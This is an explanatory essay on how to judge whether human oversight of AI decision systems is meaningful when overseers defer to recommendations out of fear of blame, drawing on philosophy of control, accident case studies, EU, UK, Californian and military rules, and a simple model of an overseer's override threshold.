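# How to tell whether human oversight of AI is real when overseers defer out of fear of blame

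## What makes human oversight of AI meaningful

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change what it does or what results from it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it in roughly these terms and takes its main purpose to be reducing risk, since a system will sometimes be wrong and somebody should notice and act. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries now call for such a person where the stakes are high. Critics doubt that this works, pointing out that organisations often adopt AI because human judgement is unreliable and then rely on human judgement to oversee it.

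The overseer is the person in this role. The recommendation is whatever the system shows her, such as a score, a label or a proposed decision. An override is a final decision that differs from the recommendation.

An AI system in a benefits office, for example, scores every claim for fraud risk. It gives one claimant a high score and recommends stopping her payments. The score is wrong because the system has confused her income with that of another person with the same name. The caseworker could override the recommendation, but she accepts it. This could happen in at least three ways. She may have reviewed the file carefully, missed the error and reached the same conclusion as the system. She may have looked at little besides the score, since the system is usually right and she trusts it. Or she may have noticed the error and concluded that the score was wrong, but accepted the recommendation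 anyway because her supervisor makes work difficult for people who override the system.

In each version, the claimant loses her money and the file shows the same score, name, date and tick in the box for "accepted". Each caseworker defers, which here means accepting the recommendation for whatever reason. Only the caseworker with the difficult supervisor defers out of fear, which means accepting a recommendation one believes is wrong because rejecting it could bring blame or punishment.

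This caseworker approves decisions one at a time, and nothing happens to a claim until she acts. In much oversight, though, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one such job, that of the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Fear shows itself differently in the two jobs. An overseer who has to approve each decision must sign something even when she is frightened, so there is a record of what she did. An overseer who monitors can give in to fear by doing nothing, which leaves no record, while stepping in can be very visible, as when someone presses a stop button and halts a production line in front of the whole shift.

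### Where the idea of meaningful control comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", according to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The British government had told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Its Ministry of Defence, however, had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and possibly a lawful one. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) addressed this mismatch. A human always sets some parameters of a mission, so requiring "human control" in a loose sense rules out almost nothing. Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. The operator must have adequate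 information about the target and its surroundings, start the attack by a positive action, and be accountable for the outcome.

A footnote in the same paper is more relevant to the frightened caseworker. Article 36 wrote there that choosing to comply with a rule has value only to the extent that the person is free to choose otherwise. The remark was about soldiers and the laws of war, but it applies to anyone whose agreement serves as a safeguard.

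Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats at the UN weapons talks in Geneva. They argued that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. The frightened caseworker passes this test because she is entirely clear about what she is doing, so if her oversight is empty, lack of awareness is not the reason.

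Diplomats have still not settled the matter. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the phrase "meaningful human control" is also used in many contexts besides weapons. There it means the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps, situations where no moral agent is responsible for what happened.

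### Tracking and tracing

One dispute in the debate over autonomous weapons was whether a human must approve every attack shortly before it happens, or whether commanders can keep control by following sound procedures when they decide to deploy a weapon. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that neither side could settle this without a theory of control, and they built one from the philosophy of free will. They started from the account of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who held that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may fail the first condition if he recognises that he ought to go out and help somebody lying in the street, but that reason does not move him to act.

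Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people, machines and procedures taken together as one decision-making system. *Tracking* is the condition that the whole system respond to the relevant human moral reasons. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief amounts to knowledge only if the person would have dropped it had it been false, and would have held it had it been true. For the benefits office the condition comes to a pair of conditionals:

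- if the facts and the rules favoured the claimant, the office would pay her;
- if they went against her, the office would stop the payments.

Both conditionals have to hold across a reasonable range of situations, including ones that have not come up, but they can have exceptions. So the caseworker who examined the file and missed the mix-up may still belong to an office that tracks the right reasons, if her examinations catch most errors of that kind. The conditional about paying fails in the case of the frightened caseworker. Whenever the system wrongly scores an honest claimant as a fraud, the payments stop whatever the claimant's file contains, even though someone in the office has read and understood it.

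The caseworker's wish to keep her job is a human reason, and an understandable one, but it has no bearing on whether the office owes this claimant money. She would have just as much reason to protect herself if the claimant were a fraudster. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The frightened caseworker relies on her supervisor's temper in the same way, so her decisions will be right when the supervisor wants what the facts support and wrong otherwise.

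The tracking condition, however, does not specify whose reasons count. Designers, legislators or managers may be in control, and their ends may be bad. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is culpable for that reason. Suppose the head of the benefits office wants payments cut and lets it be known that overrides damage careers. The office would then respond rather well to the head's reasons, and fear would be a means of control rather than an obstacle to it.

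The way out, so far as there is one, depends on which reasons count as "relevant". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant that deciding this takes moral judgement and that people may disagree. If the caseworker's post exists to judge each claim on its merits, then the relevant reasons are those merits, not the head's budget. So nobody can apply the test to an office that has never said what its reviewers are for.

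*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person, involved in designing or using the system, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think of its use as the commander's business, and its commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do, tracing fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

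The frightened caseworker seems to meet this condition too, since she knows the score is wrong and that people may blame her, but the threat of blame may excuse her. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the excuses, and responsibility can trace past the person who acted to whoever put her in that position. In a well-known thought experiment, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution and threatens to shoot all the prisoners if Jim refuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a reading in which responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who made the threat.

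By the same reasoning, the supervisor bears some of the responsibility for the stopped payments, though presumably not all of it. The captain leaves Jim no decent option, but a supervisor who threatens a poor appraisal still leaves the caseworker a choice, and a family's income may well matter more than her appraisal. The supervisor may also not know how the scoring works, and would then lack half of what tracing requires.

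Responsibility for oversight can begin before the first case. Van den Hoven, discussing pilots who may override a collision-avoidance system, has argued that operators ought to check in advance whether their working environment will let them do their duty, and that its designers ought to make this check possible. A caseworker who takes a job knowing that nobody there dares to override the system bears some responsibility before she reviews any cases, as do managers who hide the problem from new caseworkers.

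### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. For someone who has to judge whether a particular overseer is any use, the list in Sterz and colleagues is handier. An overseer is effective, they propose, if and only if she has:

- **causal power**, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
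- **epistemic access**, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it;
- **self-control**, meaning that she can decide on any of the courses open to her and carry it through;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks, while giving other relevant interests their due.

All of these come in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the task. The versions of the caseworker differ in how well they meet them.

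| Condition | Examined the file and agreed | Trusted the system | Disagreed but was afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes | Yes | Yes, if overrides stand |
| Epistemic access | Mostly; she missed this error | No; she hardly looked | Yes |
| Self-control | Yes | Yes, unless habit has taken over | Depends on the threat |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Doubtful, if she has grown careless | No |

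Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody acts on what the human does, from options that are real but unattractive. If a caseworker would lose her supervisor's goodwill by overriding the system, the override is still a real option. If the supervisor quietly reverses every override, she has only a pseudo-option and no causal power, however brave she is. The two problems would need different fixes, though they may feel much the same to the caseworker.

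In this case, the fearful overseer still has epistemic access, but she may lose it. A person who cannot act on what she finds has little reason to keep looking, and after a year she could be hard to distinguish from her trusting colleague. This is only a conjecture about how fear develops.

Self-control is the condition where the effect of fear is debatable. Sterz and colleagues list severe lack of sleep, intoxication, seizures and work so dull that anyone's mind would wander as failures of self-control, and a nervous caseworker suffers from none of them. But they define the condition in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and a grave enough threat does defeat control in that sense. The threat of dismissal with no other work in sight might be grave enough, though a disapproving look would not be.

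The overseer almost certainly lacks fitting intentions. She may still want to protect claimants from wrong scores to some extent, but her stronger wish to protect herself determines what she does. Sterz and colleagues anticipate a similar problem, in which overseers may leave a recommendation unchanged because they must file a report after every override and expect to have no good explanation.

On their account, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. A caseworker frightened by a mild threat is therefore responsible but ineffective. The claimant can justly blame her but never had a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, has little that corresponds to fitting intentions, since its provisions concern people's actions, equipment and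 training.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, a decision process that uses the power available, and parts whose own goals fit the goal of the whole. The benefits agency's goal is to pay people what they are owed. The caseworker has seen the error and has the power to correct it, but doesn't, because the caseworker's own goal is to stay out of trouble. A central point of the paper is that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and here the agency has lost a little control because of its own personnel practices.

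### The moral crumple zone

When a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even though she had limited control over what happened. Elish calls this pattern the moral crumple zone, and it is part of what overseers fear. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

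At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a journalist later said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, American coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Further down, the articles reported that the airspeed sensors had frozen, and that Airbus knew about the problem and had begun replacing the part on other aircraft. Soon after the Uber self-driving car crash, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably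 not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

An overseer doesn't need to have read Elish to understand that she will be blamed when things go wrong. The effect on her decisions is less obvious. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed for intervening, and the Uber driver for failing to intervene. Being in the crumple zone makes a person afraid of errors that will be attributed to her, and she becomes afraid of overriding only where overrides are more visibly hers than acceptances are. The benefits office looks like such a place. A wrong score that everybody accepted is treated as the system's mistake, or nobody's in particular, while a mistaken override is treated as the caseworker's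 own. A supervisor who resents overrides adds to this imbalance.

The claim that blame after accidents makes operators more cautious before them is an inference. Elish studied how the press and official reports treated operators after accidents, mostly in the United States, and wrote about perceived blame rather than legal liability. Not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer's software rather than the technicians. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already established the fault. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, when few people know much about its causes.

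### Whether the motive matters

Someone who runs the benefits office might object that the caseworker's state of mind doesn't matter, because claimants need correct decisions, whether courage or cowardice produced them. The objection gets stronger as the systems get better. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out what philosophers call the track-record argument: if a source reliably does better than you do, you will be right most often by adopting its verdict outright, since mixing in your own views only lowers your accuracy. On that argument, a timid caseworker who defers could do less harm than a confident one who overrides the system.

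Suppose the system is wrong about 50 claims in every 1,000. A frightened caseworker accepts every decision, so all 50 errors go out. A caseworker who feels free to disagree corrects 30 of the 50 but wrongly changes 10 of the 950 correct decisions, which leaves 30 errors. If she is overconfident and wrongly changes 60, the total rises to 80, and the office would have done better with the frightened caseworker. The objection is therefore right that deferring out of fear can produce fewer errors than overriding the system with bad judgement. But a caseworker who always defers is no improvement on having no overseer, because the office would send out the same 50 errors without her and would not have to pay her salary.

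Human review is valuable when the system is wrong, and a reviewer who accepts everything adds nothing in those cases. A claimant or a court also can't treat her signature as evidence about the claim, because she would have signed whatever the file contained.

Fear also differs from trust in when it leads an overseer to defer. Lange rejects the pure track-record argument and holds that a person should normally defer to a reliable system but should hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the person has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. On this view, the trusting caseworker may be justified in deferring if the system's record is good and nothing in the file should have stopped her. The frightened caseworker cannot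 be justified, because she has found the second person of the same name, which is the kind of evidence that should make her hold back. By definition, an overseer defers out of fear only when she believes she has grounds to disagree, so fear keeps her from objecting in the very cases for which the office employs her.

The reply concedes that a bad motive is no defect in itself if what counts is how the decision would have changed with the facts. In an office that promotes people for being right, a caseworker who overrides wrong scores purely to win promotion helps claimants as much as one who does it for their sake. It seems better to treat intentions as a guide to what an overseer will do in cases nobody has seen yet than as a condition in their own right, as Sterz and colleagues do. Intentions are a good guide because incentives change more easily than a settled wish to get the decision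 right.

The reply also leaves open how much an organisation loses through fear. The caseworker in the example was right about the mix-up only by stipulation. Actual overseers who disagree with a system are sometimes mistaken, and fear suppresses their mistaken overrides along with their sound ones. The loss therefore depends on how often the overseers who stayed silent were right, which we can't work out from an argument about the nature of control.

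Another objection, drawn from experience in public administration, is that fear of blame does much to make officials careful. They reread a file because they may have to explain themselves, and an overseer with nothing to fear might not read it at all. Theories of control give this objection some support. Article 36 required accountability, and tracing requires a person who knows that others may rightly react to what she has done. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that accountability, meaning an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, helps attention and self-control, and both helps and hinders fitting intentions. They report no experiment on this.

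The effect of fear of blame depends on what officials expect to be blamed for. An official who expects to explain any wrong decision, whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, has a reason to find out what is true about the claim. An equally anxious official who expects to explain herself only when she overrides the recommendation has a reason to avoid overriding it, whatever the facts of the claim. In practice, the same person will often have both fears, and both will often come from the same supervisor. It is not clear from the philosophy alone whether an organisation can remove the fear of overriding without weakening the fear of being wrong.

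## Find out what the law requires of the overseer

Some laws require an organisation to appoint a person to oversee an AI system, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. Others, chiefly data protection laws, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and those restrictions no longer apply once a person takes a real part in the decision. Under the AI Act, the benefits office has to pay for its caseworker to oversee the system. Under data protection law, her involvement frees the office from some strict rules, which gives it a reason to exaggerate her role. The scholar Ben Green has criticised oversight policies for lending legitimacy to faulty systems. Hardly any of these laws protect the caseworker from punishment if she disagrees with the system.

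### The EU AI Act

The AI Act splits the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard, override or reverse that output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

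These requirements do more for the trusting caseworker than for the frightened one. A warning about automation bias may make the trusting caseworker check the next file more carefully. The frightened caseworker already knows that the score is wrong and is able to override it, so the provider has met its Article 14 obligations in her case. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. A second reviewer will catch some honest mistakes, but will do little to counter fear if both reviewers answer to the same supervisor.

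The deployer's duties matter more here. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefits agency is the deployer, so it, not the software company, must give the caseworker her authority. The agency has a good deal of latitude in how it does this, because Article 26 lets it organise its own resources and activities. Neither article expressly forbids the agency to punish her for overriding.

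Article 26 still depends on overseers reporting problems. A deployer with reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. In the benefits office, the caseworkers are the people most likely to notice that the system keeps confusing claimants who share a name. If they keep quiet, their managers may never learn enough for the duty to apply.

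None of this binds anyone yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so an office that installs its fraud scoring in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 26 applies. The regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but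 no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough, although the specific requirement to train overseers remains.

Having a human overseer does not exempt an organisation from the rules for high-risk AI systems. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

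The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, protects overseers from reprisal, but it covers only companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. These companies must employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about drivers and couriers, and the overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. They also "enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

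Even this protection has a gap. If a courier shows a court facts suggesting that the company dismissed him for using his rights under the directive, the company has to prove that it had another reason. The directive does not expressly extend that rule to overseers, so an overseer who loses her post after a run of overrides may have to prove that the overrides were the reason.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

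The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide for all of this.

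Regulators do not accept a caseworker's signature as enough to show that a decision was not solely automated. In its summary of its own guidance and that of its European counterparts, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, says that reviewers should not routinely apply the automated recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. When somebody demands human intervention after an automated decision, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, according to European guidance that the ICO quotes. The European guidelines also advise controllers to record how much a human takes part and at what stage.

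In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing because it only supplied the score. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

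The ruling depends on how strongly the outcome follows the score, not on why the lender's staff follow it. So if nobody in the benefits office dares to depart from a high score, a claimant could argue that the score decides her case, no matter who signs the file. If that argument succeeded, she would have a remedy, but it would not help the caseworkers whose fear led them to defer.

It is unclear how widely that argument applies. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas a benefits agency may run its own scoring, and the Court did not quantify "strongly". Staff also have good reason to follow an accurate score most of the time, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they feel unable to disagree. A claimant also sees only her own file, which will not contain the agreement rate.

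### Britain and California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rule took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it is taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. For a significant decision of this kind, the controller must inform the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO sees the law as having moved from a prohibition with exceptions towards a right of challenge.

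The Act does not define "meaningful", although a minister may issue regulations on which cases qualify. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The word "discretion" could help a claimant, because somebody whose manager punishes every override has little discretion in any ordinary sense, even if their job description gives them authority.

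The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, a review that the person affected can request afterwards. The later reviewer may need more courage than the original caseworker, because she may have to contradict a colleague as well as the system. The ICO is still developing its position. It published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as a draft for consultation in March 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

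The test is looser for Britain's intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An overseer who defers out of fear still has that opportunity, so her fear would not change how the decision is classified.

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in more detail. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations don't apply if the business's reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Otherwise the business must notify people before it uses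 the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out.

These regulations apply to businesses, not government bodies, so suppose the frightened caseworker works for a private lender. She understands the score, has analysed the file and has written authority to change the result. She appears to meet the whole definition, so the lender escapes the rules even though her analysis affects nothing. A regulator could reasonably reply that she has no authority to act on her analysis if her employer punishes her for doing so, but the wording does not require that reading.

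### Weapons

The US military's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level varies with the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The military must also test it under realistic conditions and train its operators. The records of these steps would not show whether an operator who doubts a target feels able to object in front of a commander who wants the strike.

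There is no dedicated treaty to compare with the directive. During the two-year extension of the Geneva talks, a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the November 2026 conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and a single country can block an agreement because the talks work by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

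Political leaders endorsed human control in broader terms the same month. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and China's account of a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump included a similar commitment. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

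### What an inspector could ask for

Few of these rules specify what would prove that an overseer can do her job. An inspector could reasonably request records like these:

| Rule | What the overseer must be able to do | Who must ensure it | Useful evidence | Express protection if she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Provider | Instructions for use; tests of the override function | No |
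| AI Act, Article 26 | Oversee with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Training records; written power to override; system logs | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Override automated decisions about workers | The platform company | Staffing and training records; the evaluation due every two years; disciplinary records | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Weigh all the data and change the decision | Controller | Risk assessment describing the human role; history of overrides | No |
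| UK rule of 2025 | Exercise real influence and alter the decision | Controller | Reviewers' reasons; history of overrides | No |
| California regulations | Interpret and analyse the output; change the decision | Business | Reviewers' notes; written authority | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Military officials and commanders | Weapons reviews; test results; training records | No |

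Records like the AI Act's logs reveal little about fear. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. An inspector may be able to see from them when the caseworker departed from a score, if the system records her final decision. The logs will not cover her annual appraisal, and the office may have deleted them by then. To find reprisals, the inspector would have to compare overrides with appraisals, transfers and dismissals over several years.

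### Authority that nobody dares to use

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why oversight that looks adequate on paper fails. Organisations tend to assume, for example, that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case, or that explanations of its output will help people catch errors. They also assume that operators have the authority to decide, but the EDPS warns that in practice operators may accept a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if it later turns out to have been right. The passage gives no figure for how often this happens.

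The EDPS's example for this warning is more about a lack of power than about fear. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, even if its members were unafraid to object.

A Polish case in the same paper fits better. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Heavy workloads and poor training also limited the advisers, so we cannot attribute all their agreement with the algorithm to this pressure.

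The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. Participants tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether those interests were explicit or only implied. The experiment tested loyalty rather than fear of punishment, but it suggests that a manager can influence an overseer without forbidding overrides.

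The EDPS concludes that operators can exercise real agency only if they do not fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system. It recommends that external auditors check whether an organisation's culture encourages people to challenge the system. Where operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system is in effect deciding alone and to arrange oversight accordingly. The EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation, so a claimant could not cite the paper as a ruling on what the AI Act means. The paper is better evidence on whether oversight works in practice. An inspector who reads job descriptions may be satisfied that a caseworker has the authority to override, but if using that authority brings punishment, it protects a claimant only if the threat is mild or the caseworker is unusually brave.

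### Whether "support" includes protection from reprisal

If the AI Act's high-risk rules already applied and the agency moved the caseworker to a worse post for overriding the AI too often, whether it had broken Article 26 would depend on what "authority" and "support" mean in that article. Plaintiffs suing the American insurer UnitedHealth allege similar treatment, saying that it disciplined staff who departed from an algorithm's predictions.

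The argument for including protection starts from the Act's purpose: oversight must be effective and aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. EU courts normally read a provision in the light of its purpose, and an overseer who suffers for every override cannot serve that purpose. "Support" must also mean something beyond competence, training and authority. It could mean time, tools and expert advice, but if a trained caseworker with full powers holds back only because of her supervisor, the support she needs is backing from management. The SCHUFA ruling lends this argument some weight, since the Court considered what happened in practice, not just the formal division of roles.

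The main argument against reading protection from dismissal into the AI Act's word "authority" comes from the Platform Work Directive, which the European Parliament voted for in April 2024, a month after it voted for the AI Act. The directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and a separate sentence protects them from dismissal. That sentence would have been pointless if "authority" already included protection. The GDPR likewise forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing her job. Lawmakers knew how to write such a clause, so they presumably left it out of the AI Act on purpose. Deployers facing large fines can also fairly expect clear notice of their duties, and they need to be able to correct an overseer who overrides the system carelessly.

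The comparison with the directive is persuasive about "authority" but less so about "support", which is not on the directive's list of what overseers need. The lawmakers may have used "support" in the AI Act as a broad word for what they spelled out in the directive, or they may have meant only staffing and technical help. The worry about careless overseers can be met, because an agency can retrain or discipline a caseworker for poor judgement, whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation, without penalising overrides as such.

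"Support" probably rules out the plainest abuses, such as an instruction never to override or a penalty for overriding regardless of merit. It is much less likely to give the caseworker a personal right to her old post, which would depend on national employment law. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but a caseworker who changes a score is not reporting a breach. If it is a breach of Article 26 to punish overrides, she could report the punishment and gain protection that way. The EU's amendments of July 2026 direct the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26, which could settle the meaning of "support".

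## Work out what the overseer risks by disagreeing

Few laws protect the caseworker if she disagrees with the system, so whether she overrides a wrong score may depend on how she expects her office to treat her afterwards. Her expectations fit into a two-by-two table, because she either follows or overrides the recommendation, and the system is either right or wrong about the claim.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
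|---|---|---|
| She follows the recommendation | No blame | *F*, the blame for following a mistake |
| She overrides it | *V* + *k*, the blame for a mistaken override plus the fixed cost | *k*, the fixed cost alone |

The fixed burden k is what an overseer faces after any override, regardless of who was right, such as a form, an awkward talk with the supervisor or a mark in a monthly count. V and F are averages that include the cases where nobody notices the mistake, so a severe punishment that is rarely imposed may count for less than a mild one that always is. The units don't matter as long as all three quantities use the same ones.

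Let p be the probability, in her own estimate, that the system is wrong about this claim. If she follows the recommendation, she expects blame of pF. If she overrides it, she pays k whatever happens, and V as well if the system was right, which makes (1 − p)V + k. An overseer who wants only to protect herself overrides when that is the cheaper course, so when (1 − p)V + k < pF. Rearranged, the condition is

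p > (V + k)/(V + F).

The right-hand side is her threshold, meaning how sure she has to be that the system is wrong before she will override it.

If V equals F and k is zero, the threshold is 50%. She overrides whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right, and self-protection doesn't distort her decisions. If V is 9 and F is 1, with k still zero, the threshold is 90%. She will then sign claims even when she is 60% or 85% sure the score is wrong, and each time she does, she is deferring out of fear. If V and F are both 5 and k is 2, the threshold is 70%. This last office treats both kinds of mistake equally, and perhaps nobody there meant to frighten her, but the bother of overriding stops her from doing it unless she is more than 70% sure the system is wrong.

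The caseworker who found a second person with the claimant's name has a p close to 1. Her override is almost certain to be correct, so even a large V hardly affects her. She stays silent only if k is at least as large as F, which is where the threshold reaches 100%. This means she expects at least as much trouble for overriding at all as for letting a wrong score through. The same holds if she thinks nobody would believe her, because an override that her supervisor wrongly takes for a mistake gets her into as much trouble as a real one. An assessor who asks only what happened to people whose overrides turned out badly would learn about V but not why she stays silent.

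Even a threshold of 50% may be too high for the claimants. Suppose that wrongly stopping a family's payments does four times as much harm as wrongly paying a fraudster. The office should then keep paying whenever the chance that the fraud score is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. A purely self-interested caseworker would do this if V were 1, F were 4 and k were zero. An office that wants the fear of blame to improve caseworkers' decisions should therefore blame each mistake in proportion to the harm it does, rather than blaming both equally.

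Hardly anyone cares only about protecting themselves. If the caseworker in the 90% office would also feel bad about a family losing its income, that discomfort adds to F. If it adds 5, the threshold falls to 9/15, or 60%. She may also have options the table leaves out, such as asking a colleague or sending the file back for more evidence.

### How a recommendation changes preferences

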